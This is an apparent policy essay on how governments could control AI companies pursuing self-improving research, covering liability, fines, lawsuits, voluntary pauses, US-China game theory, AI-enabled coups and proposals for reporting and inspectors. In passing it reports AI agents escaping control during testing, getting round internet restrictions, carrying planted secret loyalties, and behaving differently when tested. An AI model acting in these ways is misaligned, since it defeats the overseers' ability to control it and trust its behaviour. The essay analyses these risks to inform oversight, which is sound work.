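Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised $81.3 billion. Under American securities law, investors who bought them can sue over a materially false or missing statement in the registration documents without proving that Anthropic knew about the error. Readers of its voluntary Risk Reports have no comparable right.

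This may explain why Anthropic disclosed in an investor filing, apparently before anywhere else, that it had crossed its threshold for faster research. As a listed company, it must also file regular financial reports and tell investors about material risks. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, could eventually receive more information. In December 2025, the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee made a nonbinding recommendation that public companies disclose what board arrangements they have for overseeing their AI.

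But securities law protects people from paying too much for shares, and a frank warning satisfies it. Once Anthropic has told buyers that its technology might pose existential risks to humanity, they can't complain that it hid the possibility. Damages depend on investors' losses, so shareholders would have little to sue for if a fault hurt thousands of other people without lowering the share price. The front page of Anthropic's filing carries the standard notice that the SEC has not approved the shares or confirmed that the document is accurate.

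### Naming one person

Financial regulators address the problem of many hands more directly, by making firms say in advance who will answer for what. American brokers must name the people who supervise their staff and automated systems. The National Law Review suggests doing the same for highly autonomous AI. The named person would need the authority to pause or restrict the system and enough knowledge to judge when to do so. The firm would keep written procedures for monitoring the system and for passing problems to a human reviewer. Supervision would be closest for models that can change their own code.

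Britain has gone further with banks, where regulators can fine senior managers personally for failing to take reasonable steps. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many lost access to their accounts. The Prudential Regulation Authority, one of Britain's bank regulators, later fined the former chief information officer £81,620 for how he oversaw the supplier that ran the move. It had to show only that he had not done enough to find out whether the supplier was ready, not that he wrote the faulty software or understood every part of it.

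In the invented case, the same approach would have made one executive responsible for everything that grades a model's practice answers. She would have had a strong personal reason to ask how many graders had changed that month and who had read them, and a parliamentary committee would have known whom to summon.

A named supervisor can also become a scapegoat. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. This is likely to happen if a company names a middle manager, or if it makes one person supervise 400 AI-written changes a day. The rule is fair only if the supervisor can refuse to sign and a refusal stops the work.

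### What the fines amount to

The amount a regulator can fine the company itself depends on the law it uses. The AI Act allows the Commission to fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. California is seeking $2,500 from each OpenAI defendant for each violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. For comparison, Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that consumer-protection litigation won $942 million from Meta.

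For comparison with these sums, Anthropic's filings list third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, or about $184 million a day.

| Penalty | Amount | Time Anthropic takes to earn that revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair Competition Law, one violation | $2,500 | About one second |
| SB 53, maximum for one violation | $1 million | About eight minutes |
| Meta's consumer-protection penalty | $942 million | About five days |
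| AI Act, 3% of $33.24 billion (revenue for January to September 2026) | $997 million | About five and a half days |

Anthropic made an operating loss that quarter despite its revenue, so a billion-dollar fine would hurt more than the last column suggests. But the AI Act bases fines on the preceding year's turnover, which strongly favours a company growing this fast. A fine in late 2026 would be based on turnover in 2025, and Anthropic took in only $2.5 billion in the first nine months of that year. Three per cent of that is $75 million, or about ten hours of its current revenue.

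When fines are set per violation, the total depends on how a court counts violations. OpenAI told the attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 incidents counted once, the penalty would be $200,000 for each defendant. If a court counted every misled customer or every intrusion by every agent, the total could be very large. Matching the Meta penalty would take about 377,000 violations. SB 53 leaves less room to count many violations, since failing to publish a document or report an incident may well be one violation.

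In the California case, the state is seeking fines, but the more serious threats are its requests that OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and that a judge order changes in how the company works.

### The cases now in progress

California sued on 16 November under its Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers a whole community. Neither law was written with AI in mind. The suit supports the view that existing law is adequate, because it challenges training and testing that took place before any release and doesn't require an incident to fit one of SB 53's narrow categories. But it came four months after the attack, and no court has ruled on it. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major developer has found, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened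 its safeguards.

Enforcement by lawsuit might discourage companies from disclosing incidents. The figure of 80 incidents came from OpenAI, and Bonta has used it against the company. Another developer might conclude that it should look less hard for incidents or describe them more vaguely. The state would answer that OpenAI was less open than this implies. According to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), the state accuses the company of stonewalling its investigations and had served a subpoena in October. A legislature could reduce the problem by setting lower penalties for incidents that a company reports promptly and much higher ones for those it hides.

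Two other sets of plaintiffs have asked courts to restrict self-improvement itself. On 14 October eight states sued OpenAI separately, mainly over harm that ChatGPT allegedly does to children and other users. The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* reports that they also want to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it shows the models are aligned with human values. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) says only some of the demands include this restriction. A judge who found that a chatbot had given a teenager dangerous advice might reasonably question how that relates to the way the company trains its next model.

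The nonprofits' suit of 12 November targets the research more directly. They want an immediate ban on each defendant developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model. Legal Reader's *Internet Safety Groups, Consumer Advocates Sue AI Industry Over New Risks* reports that the order would also stop work on AI designed to keep improving without human oversight. Private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law must first show that they have lost money or property, which the attorney general need not do. If the nonprofits show this, they will be asking one trial judge to decide a question that legislatures have avoided, based on the expert evidence the two sides choose to present.

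Federal enforcement is at an earlier stage. An official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive act of this kind, but it can reach a settlement that binds the company for years and then penalise any breach. Facebook settled with the FTC in 2012 over broken privacy promises and paid $5 billion for violating the settlement in 2019, seven years later, and an AI developer could change a great deal in that time.

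European enforcement also starts with questions, and the Commission can demand documents and information from providers of general-purpose models. A company that refuses or gives a misleading answer risks the same 3% fine as one that breaks the Act's main rules. That makes a request harder to ignore than a committee's invitation, but the Commission still has to recognise that an answer is misleading.

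### Pauses that nobody ordered

Much of this law, including SB 53's rule on safety frameworks, punishes companies for breaking their own commitments, so a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, a change that needed no outside approval. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that under the new policy the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

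Governments have also settled for promises. On 29 September President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), but no court can enforce it. It could still have some indirect effect, because shareholders would have much the same case as in *Hughes v. Hu* against a board that set up the committee and then ignored its warnings.

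Yet both companies stopped some work in 2026 when nobody could make them. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. It wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had also delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and suspended its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In September, after an agent got round restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI made a broader pause, stopping training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

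These pauses are evidence that companies respond to more than legal compulsion. Idle computing capacity is expensive, and both companies were preparing to go public or expected to. Fear of lawsuits, damage to their reputations and real concern among staff may all have contributed, and outsiders can't tell how much each mattered. But OpenAI's pauses followed incidents, and the company chose which work to stop and for how long.

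Amodei made a broader promise on the day Anthropic listed. He said the company would pace its training and deployment for as long as safety required and "will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Three weeks earlier, Mowshowitz had read the registration statement as saying that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. Shareholders would probably struggle to hold Amodei to this stronger promise, because courts tend to treat such broad assurances as too vague to mislead anyone.

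OpenAI's board could have ordered the August pause or extended it. Delaware's attorney general gained some influence over the company in October 2025, when she agreed not to oppose its restructuring on terms that let a safety committee halt the release of a model. The committee's power concerns releases, so it would not obviously cover a training run. If OpenAI had ignored a pause that its published framework required, California's attorney general could only have sued for a penalty of up to $1 million. Before acting, the European Commission would have had to establish that the AI Act covered the models.

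If California had won an injunction in July, OpenAI would have needed the court's permission before it restarted its largest run. The prospect of such an order might discourage a company from announcing a problem, and judges are poorly placed to decide when a training environment is safe again. But without an injunction, OpenAI's own executives decided on 28 August that the safeguards were good enough, and no public body had the right to see the evidence first.

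## Whether governments are independent enough to exercise control

A public body with the right to see OpenAI's evidence in August might still have let the training run restart. Officials may fear that a halt would help a rival country. They may rely on the developer for defence, tax revenue or advice, or their party may take money from the industry. A government can hire its own experts, find other suppliers and require parties to disclose donations, but none of that changes what a rival government does.

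### Whether to start when a rival might

At a meeting on AI safety in October 2026, some participants compared recursive self-improvement to a prisoner's dilemma, and others rejected the comparison. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) tests the comparison with a small game.

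The two players could be companies or countries. Each either starts recursive self-improvement or holds back. Starting brings a player a benefit of 1 and brings the other player nothing. Each start also causes expected damage of *r*, which both players suffer equally, even if only one of them started. If the damage from two starts adds up, one player's payoffs are:

| | Rival starts | Rival holds back |
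|---|---|---|
| Player starts | 1 − 2*r* | 1 − *r* |
| Player holds back | −*r* | 0 |

Starting changes a player's own payoff by 1 − *r* whatever the rival does, so both players start if *r* is below 1. Each then ends up with 1 − 2*r*. If *r* is above 1/2, this is less than the zero each would get if neither started, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma only when *r* is between 1/2 and 1. When *r* is above 1, starting harms the player who starts more than it helps, and self-interest is enough to prevent it.

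The result changes if the danger doesn't depend on how many players start self-improving AI. Conitzer supposes that it either always ends in disaster, no matter who starts it, or never does. A second player then adds no risk by starting, and each player gets 1 − *r* when both start.

| *r* | Damage adds up | A second start adds no damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Both start, and each gains 1/2 | Both start, and each gains 3/4 |
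| 3/4 | Both start, and each loses 1/2 | Both start, and each gains 1/4 |
| 3/2 | Neither starts | Either both start and each loses 1/2, or neither starts |

Conitzer thinks the last case in the right-hand column is close to a common argument for going ahead, that the other side will do it anyway. A player that starts gets −1/2 whatever the rival does. One that holds back gets 0 if the rival also holds back, but −3/2 if the rival starts. A player that expects the rival to start should start too, though both would be better off if neither did. Conitzer compares them to two tenants of a house that may be so flammable that a single candle would burn it down. If one tenant is about to light a candle, the other might as well light one too. He thinks the tenants could get into this position through habit, if they had always used tiny candles and now only large ones were on sale. He also thinks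 they should be able to agree to stop.

Under the same payoffs, whether a side should hold back depends on how likely its rival is to do so. If that probability is *p*, holding back is worth −3/2 × (1 − *p*) on average, which is better than −1/2 only if *p* is above 2/3. For any *r* above 1, *p* has to exceed 1/*r*. If *r* is 10, an 11% chance that the other side will hold back is enough, so even rivals who barely trust each other should hold back. Nobody has measured *r*, but Conitzer says most people at the meeting would have put it far above 3/2.

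The game leaves out any advantage in being first. Suppose the damage adds up, *r* is 3/2, and a player that holds back while its rival starts loses an extra 1 by falling behind. Holding back then yields −5/2 if the rival starts, which is worse than the −2 from joining in. Each player now needs to trust the other to hold back, whereas without the extra loss neither would have started. If a player that starts alone also gains an extra 1, starting is better whatever the rival does, and both players end up with −2. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma at a level of risk where Conitzer's version is not.

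*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses another two-player game to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. It acknowledges that real governments also try to stay in office, and that a country that lost the race might keep building its own system.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

President Trump's statements imply a low *r* and a large loss from coming second. In September he called the idea of AI taking over "a hoax", according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. In November he told CBS that the risks were manageable and that he didn't mind guardrails but did not want "a deep second position" behind China, according to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*. When he claimed that China had no guardrails, his interviewer, Ross Douthat, replied that it had those of a totalitarian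 state, according to Lautier's *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*. Since 2023 China has also required many public chatbots to pass a security assessment, although it largely concerns the content they may produce.

Trump's officials were talking to China even while he dismissed the need for limits. On 24 September he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Roytburg (2026) reported the same day, in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, that the two countries had just held their first dialogue on AI. On 25 September the White House announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China's statement the next day was almost identical, but had "AI" in place of the White House's "Super Intelligence"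 (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

Both statements promised another exchange in or by November. On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The presidents met on 19 November. The most specific result that either government has described is an agreement, announced by Bessent, that people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep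 humans in charge of military AI*. Xi also called for AI to remain under human control, according to the state-owned Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

In the game, restraint depends on how likely each side thinks it is that the other will hold back. A rule about weapons doesn't cover research, and an incident channel reports accidents, which can happen whether development is slow or fast. A working channel could still build some trust. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents. In the United States, those rules have so far come from states such as California. But according to Lautier, an order that Trump signed in December 2025 directs the Justice Department to challenge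 state AI laws in court, so his administration may end up opposing the laws that its incident channel needs.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. He sees America as ahead, but China as close enough to believe it can catch up. Bessent described a wider gap the day after Shenzhen, saying China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If Bessent is right, a pause of a few months would be unlikely to leave the United States a distant second. But a good model depends on more than chips, and China can still buy or rent some American chips.

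Rivalry between countries explains a government's refusal to halt research much better than it explains a refusal to require reports about that research. A halt gives rival countries time to advance, whereas filing an incident report takes a developer a few days of staff work. A government that resists both probably has other reasons too.

### What governments need from the companies

In July 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic now earns that much in a little over a day and hardly needs the money, but the department may well need the models. Bessent described a broader dependence when he said that America's best defence against attacks using Chinese models was for its own companies to stay at the frontier. Officials who believe this have a reason not to stop those companies, even if the companies have never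 lobbied them.

The government has nevertheless shown that it is willing to hurt a supplier. In February 2026 the department insisted on the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, so Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Anthropic sued. The episode counts against the view that Washington is too dependent on AI companies to confront them, although the government was punishing a developer for setting limits on its model rather than for lacking them.

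Governments also depend on the industry's share prices, through taxes and voters' pensions. In November the Democrats won control of both houses of Congress, which raised investors' fears of tighter regulation. *Тръмп е готов да работи с демократите по предпазни мерки* (Vesti.bg) reports that the Nasdaq index fell 5.5% on 5 November, its largest one-day drop since April 2025, and that the companies in it lost $2.5 trillion in value. The timing doesn't prove that fear of regulation caused the drop. But *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that after Shenzhen, Trump said he was open to reasonable rules, though "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". A government that judges a safety rule by the next day's share prices will find it hard to adopt one that slows the industry.

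Governments' dependence on companies' expertise is harder to see. On 3 December, officials met the companies that had signed the White House accord. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House said that both groups "reiterated the government's assessment" that the companies' recent discoveries about cryptography posed no immediate and widespread threat. The assessment may well be correct, but the companies' agreement adds little support because they had made the discoveries and had an interest in the answer. Britain's AI Security Institute reduces this dependence by employing its own researchers to test models, although it still relies on developers for access before release.

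### The industry's money and its limits

The political group Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favour strict AI rules. Much of the money came from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who support regulation. The two groups want different laws, but legislators who hear mainly from them will hear little from people with no stake in an AI company.

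It is hard to prove that donations changed any particular decision, because a politician who opposes regulation would attract the industry's money anyway. The accord is a more direct sign of influence, since the companies it covers will choose their own auditors and set their own standards for internal controls, without needing an official's approval for either. They agreed at the December meeting to hire the auditors by the end of that month and to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027.

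The elections suggest that the industry's influence has limits. Trump had favoured letting companies regulate themselves, but after his party's defeat he said he would work with Democrats on safeguards. Democratic representative Yassamin Ansari wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence, according to VOA. The new majority takes over in January 2027, and Trump could veto whatever it passes.

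### Employees who can refuse

Employees can sometimes stop a company when neither the government nor the board does. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a military contract to analyse drone footage, and the company decided not to renew it. But employees don't always favour caution. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and the company reinstated him within days. Both companies gave way because they needed these employees to do the work.

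Automated research weakens the leverage engineers have when they refuse orders or resign. *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (Piper, September 2026) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic intend to have hundreds of thousands of AI agents do their research while a few human teams try to interpret reports written by AI systems. An engineer who refused an order would then delay very little, and one who resigned would be easy to replace. Conitzer recounts that Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic that month and accused them of "gambling with our lives". His warning reached a wide audience, but the research continued.

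Leaks would also become rarer. Suppose each person who knows about a serious abuse has a 1% chance of revealing it, independently of the others. If 1,000 people know, the chance that at least one reveals it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. If 20 people know, it is about 18%, and a leader could lower it further by choosing those 20 for their loyalty. Laws that protect whistleblowers cannot make up for this, because they work only if somebody who knows is willing to talk.

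AI systems might take over part of the employees' role, since current models refuse some requests. But whoever controls a model's training can remove those refusals.

### Seizing power with a small staff

In 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that AI could allow a handful of people, or even one, to seize control of a country. Past coups needed soldiers to obey and officials to keep working, and many failed because those people refused. The researchers describe several ways AI could remove that obstacle. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey no one else. Someone inside a developer could give a model a secret loyalty, which it might pass on to its successors much as model A passed on its flaw. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, hack and design weapons.

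One reply is that armies and police forces still consist mostly of people. This is reassuring for now, but will be less so as forces automate. In September the Pentagon announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command. Another reply is that a country with several comparable AI developers would have some means of resisting a seizure of power, but this is true only while no single group gets far ahead. A would-be dictator would also have to trust the AI with nearly everything after dismissing the people who might have checked it, so the attempt could end with the AI in charge. That risk might deter a careful plotter, but it makes any attempt more dangerous for everyone else.

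These possibilities are a strong argument for public control of AI companies. Voters did not choose the executives who decide what the most capable models will obey. If one of those executives planted a secret loyalty in a model, outside inspection might be the only way to find it, and competitors that had fallen far behind could not stop the leading company. Police, courts and armies exist partly to prevent private groups from taking power by force. A government that waited until an AI company was stronger than its own agencies would give up that protection.

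The same possibilities are an equally strong reason to limit the state. A president already commands the army and police, so he would need less from AI than a company executive would. Today a government that seized an AI developer would have to keep most of the developer's staff, because AI agents still often need human help on longer tasks. Once research was fully automated, the government might need only the model's weights, the data centres and a few dozen operators. Everyone else could resign without stopping the work. Anthropic was able to refuse the Pentagon in February because it was a separate organisation with its own lawyers, and a takeover would have removed that check.

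The risk of political abuse depends largely on which powers the state gets. An agency that can halt a training run, but cannot operate the model or direct the research, can't use the model to spy on the government's opponents. It could still threaten companies that displease the president. Lautier reports that Trump told CBS the Justice Department could manage AI's risks, then said he had advised the head of one large AI company, whom he did not name, to prepare for prison. Companies would have some protection against such threats if the agency had to give reasons for its orders and a court could overturn them quickly. Public ownership would need much stronger safeguards, because officials would control everything the models could do.

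### What one government could stop alone

Politicians and executives often say that no government can control AI by itself, which is broadly true of stopping the research everywhere but much less true of stopping the companies that lead it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters, most of their researchers and much of their computing power in the United States, so Congress could regulate their training runs without asking any other country. A large data centre uses as much electricity as a city, so a company could hardly hide one from the grid operator. It also could not easily move abroad to escape a halt, because it would need licences to export the best chips to many countries.

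Control over chip exports also gives the United States some power over other countries' research. The most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence is the H200, which is not the company's best. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a rule announced on 16 November also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where Chinese companies could rent them through data centres. In Conitzer's game, each player decides for itself whether to start, but export controls can delay a rival that has already decided to. They give rivals a reason to make their own chips, though, and can't stop a rival whose chips are good enough.

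The United States shares this power with the Netherlands and Taiwan. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of those chips. Either government could disrupt the supply, but a cut-off would take months or years to slow a developer that already had data centres full of chips. Both governments also depend on American goodwill, and Taiwan relies on American weapons.

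Most other governments can withhold only access to their markets, land and electricity. The European Union can keep a model from hundreds of millions of customers, which is a serious threat to a company that wants to sell to them. But the threat affects only what the company sells, so the company could give up European sales of one product and continue its research. Australia could refuse to host data centres, but that would not delay a training run in Texas.

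The government with the most power over AI research therefore also has the strongest reasons not to use that power. Trump has reportedly put off tougher chip limits, and before leaving for Shenzhen he told reporters that he didn't want to insult China just before he arrived. He has also suggested that China could buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. The November rule exempts companies headquartered in the United States, including those whose AI systems are already helping to build their successors.

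## Proposed ways to restore public control

Most proposals for public control start with letting governments see AI research, which a government might insist on even if it won't halt the research. In September 2026, Alan Chan and 21 co-authors argued in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that policymakers should find out how far automated research has gone and develop ways to pace it. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known academic researchers in AI, and people from companies that the rules would bind, such as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Their involvement doesn't commit their employers to anything, but it makes it harder for the companies to call the idea unworkable.

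### Compulsory reports

Chan's group suggests requiring companies to send standard reports to governments and outside auditors. Some figures would help to estimate whether research could accelerate by itself. For example, companies would report how they divide spending among researchers, compute for experiments, and compute for running AI systems that do research, which economists have had to guess. Other figures, such as the share of research contributions that AI produces, would help to detect an acceleration that had already begun. Companies would also explain how they decide to widen a model's internal use, where models take part in high-stakes decisions, and what has gone wrong. The strictest requirements would apply to companies whose models are best at AI research, whether or not they sell those models.

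Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, has a more detailed plan. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) want CAISSI, the federal centre for AI standards, to write a first version of a reporting standard quickly and strengthen it later. They think AI agents already do nearly all the work of carrying out research, so the standard would focus on who reviews that work and who makes the decisions.

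Their own calculations illustrate the need for a common standard. From Anthropic's figures, they estimate that people review at most about 0.0001% of its agents' activity, or one transcript in a million. For OpenAI, they estimate that between 0.001% and 0.01% of coding sessions were escalated for review. These estimates are not directly comparable, despite the tenfold to hundredfold gap, because the first covers what people reviewed and the second covers what a monitor escalated. Both concern only the search for harmful behaviour, so they exclude engineers' ordinary reading of code.

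A legal duty to report would give a regulator information and the authority to demand it, but vague terms could delay that duty for years. In comments on another proposed framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, nobody had settled which incidents the law covers. At that pace, the scope of an AI reporting law passed in 2027 would still be unsettled in 2031.

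### Evaluators inside the company

Companies choose what to count in their reports, so Chan's group also suggests placing auditors inside some companies. Dario Amodei made a similar proposal in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, outside assessors with nearly the same access as employees. OpenAI soon made the same pledge. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic also wants the law to require such evaluators. Neither pledge covers comprehension audits, which would test whether staff understand their own work.

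The nearest thing to a trial is METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic, which began before either pledge. METR appointed and paid its own staff and took no fee, but Anthropic could redact parts of what the staff wrote. Anthropic had no legal obligation to let the evaluators in and has none to let them return. Refusing payment removes one conflict of interest, but an evaluator that relies on a company's goodwill for access still has a reason not to offend it. Bodkin and colleagues consider compulsory audits stronger if the company can't choose the auditor.

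Chan's group cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a model. The commission hires and pays the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants and reassigns them after at most seven years so that they don't grow too close to plant staff. Industry fees cover most of its budget, so the plants pay for inspection, but they can't choose or dismiss the inspectors. An AI version would need to pay enough to compete with developers for inspectors, but the cost would be small compared with what developers spend on compute.

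Public inspectors would also need a rule about what they may publish. Companies that support independent reviews don't necessarily agree that the public should read them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) cites an October Reuters report on a dispute over publishing such reviews.

### Licensed private verifiers

Another option is to license private firms to do the inspecting. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, start from two problems. The first, which they call a technical deficit, is that legislatures and regulators struggle to turn legal requirements into technical ones quickly enough. The second, a democratic deficit, arises if industry writes the technical standards instead, because private companies then make choices about values that democratically accountable bodies should make. Gillian Hadfield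 is a legal scholar, and Jack Clark is the Anthropic co-founder who also signed the September paper.

Under one proposal, the government would decide what result it wants and private regulators would work out how to check it. For example, the government might require that no research agent be able to switch off its own monitoring. Each developer would have to hire a licensed firm, and the firms would devise tests for this requirement and compete for business. The government would supervise the firms and could withdraw their licences. The government would still choose the goals, but the technical judgement would come from private firms, which can pay experts more.

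A bill in Congress from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would require verification of the most powerful models. According to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, which supports the bill, verifiers would monitor risk continuously and report to the federal standards centre at least twice a year. If a verifier found a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it. This goes further than any power in SB 53, but it applies only to deployment. At the recent rate, the task horizon would grow about 2.8 times in the six months between reports.

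The scheme's weak point is the verifiers' independence. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, objects to letting developers choose who certifies them. The market is tiny, and a verifier with two equal clients, for example, would lose half its income if it failed one and that client went elsewhere. Weil would require liability insurance instead, because an insurer that misjudges a risk loses its own money. Like the developers' own liability, insurance works for ordinary accidents but not for a catastrophe whose damages exceed what the policy covers. The government could more simply assign verifiers to developers, though this would reduce the competition that the scheme depends on.

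Any system of checks before release also needs a rule for what happens if the checker runs out of time. The main element of the framework on which the Institute for Security and Technology commented is a compulsory evaluation by the federal centre. But the centre cannot block a release, and a developer may go ahead if the centre misses its deadline. A government could therefore weaken the rule by understaffing the centre, without repealing anything. Hadfield has acknowledged that private firms can't make up for an absent state, writing with Freedman in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* that private governance cannot do the things that only government can.

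### Where to draw a line

A law could also impose stricter duties once self-improvement passes a set threshold. The Institute for Security and Technology reports broad agreement that systems capable of recursive self-improvement need a new kind of oversight, but no consensus on what kind. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the first in the institute's series on the subject, Jackson asks how to tell recursive self-improvement apart from routine AI development and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Configuration matters because the same model is riskier with access to the training code and no reviewer than it is in a chat window.

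The 25 AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) split over whether regulatory "red lines" were a good idea, but almost all favoured measures that increase transparency. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The group, interviewed in August and September 2025, included eleven current or former research scientists at frontier developers and nine academics.

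Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 accepted. Ten of the 25 came through personal contacts or referrals, partly from an AI safety training programme, so the sample may over-represent worried researchers. The study also used an AI model, Claude, to sort participants' positions for its charts. Even so, the group's division over red lines is more notable because people this concerned about the risk might have been expected to welcome a firm limit.

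One participant quoted by Bodkin and colleagues said that the more concrete a red line is, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger that prompted it. A line based on test scores is concrete, but a company would have a reason to score low, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. A line based on the pace of research is closer to the danger but much harder to measure. METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, so if the law had set a limit of two, whether the company had crossed it could have been disputed.

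A limit on self-improvement could instead depend on what people still do. In 2024 a group of Chinese and Western scientists agreed in Beijing that no AI system should improve itself unless a person explicitly approves and helps. But a company could meet that standard by having an engineer approve hundreds of changes without reading them.

How precise the threshold needs to be depends on what happens when a company crosses it. A rough threshold is good enough for triggering an extra inspection, since a mistake wastes a few weeks of someone's time. But if crossing it halts a training programme that costs millions of dollars a day, a rough threshold will lead to lawsuits or pressure to raise it. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes a middle course. Once a company crossed the threshold, the government would give it incentives to move compute and staff from risky automated research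 to new applications, safety research or work that makes society more resilient. Research would continue, but less of it would go into making the next model more capable.

### Slowing the research down

Support for some way of slowing AI development has grown inside the companies. More than 1,300 employees of American frontier developers signed an open letter asking the government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development (Fist and Khan, *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*). The official OpenAI and Anthropic accounts endorsed the letter. Pachocki wrote in September that development should go only as fast as confidence in its safety allows, and that voluntary frameworks might have to become mandatory standards (Kumari, 2026, *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*).

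The most specific plan is in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, by Eli Lifland and three colleagues. They would limit the compute companies may spend on making models more capable, and require a delay before a new model may work on AI research. The government would measure the models' capabilities and adjust how companies must allocate their compute. It could also cap the capability of models that companies use to automate AI research, and might raise the cap over time. Outside evaluators could test internal models, keeping some tests private so that companies could not train for them.

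How much a compute limit would slow research depends on how far researchers can do without experiments. If compute and labour matter in proportion to spending, and compute makes up two-thirds of it, halving the compute would reduce research effort to

0.5^0.67 ≈ 0.63

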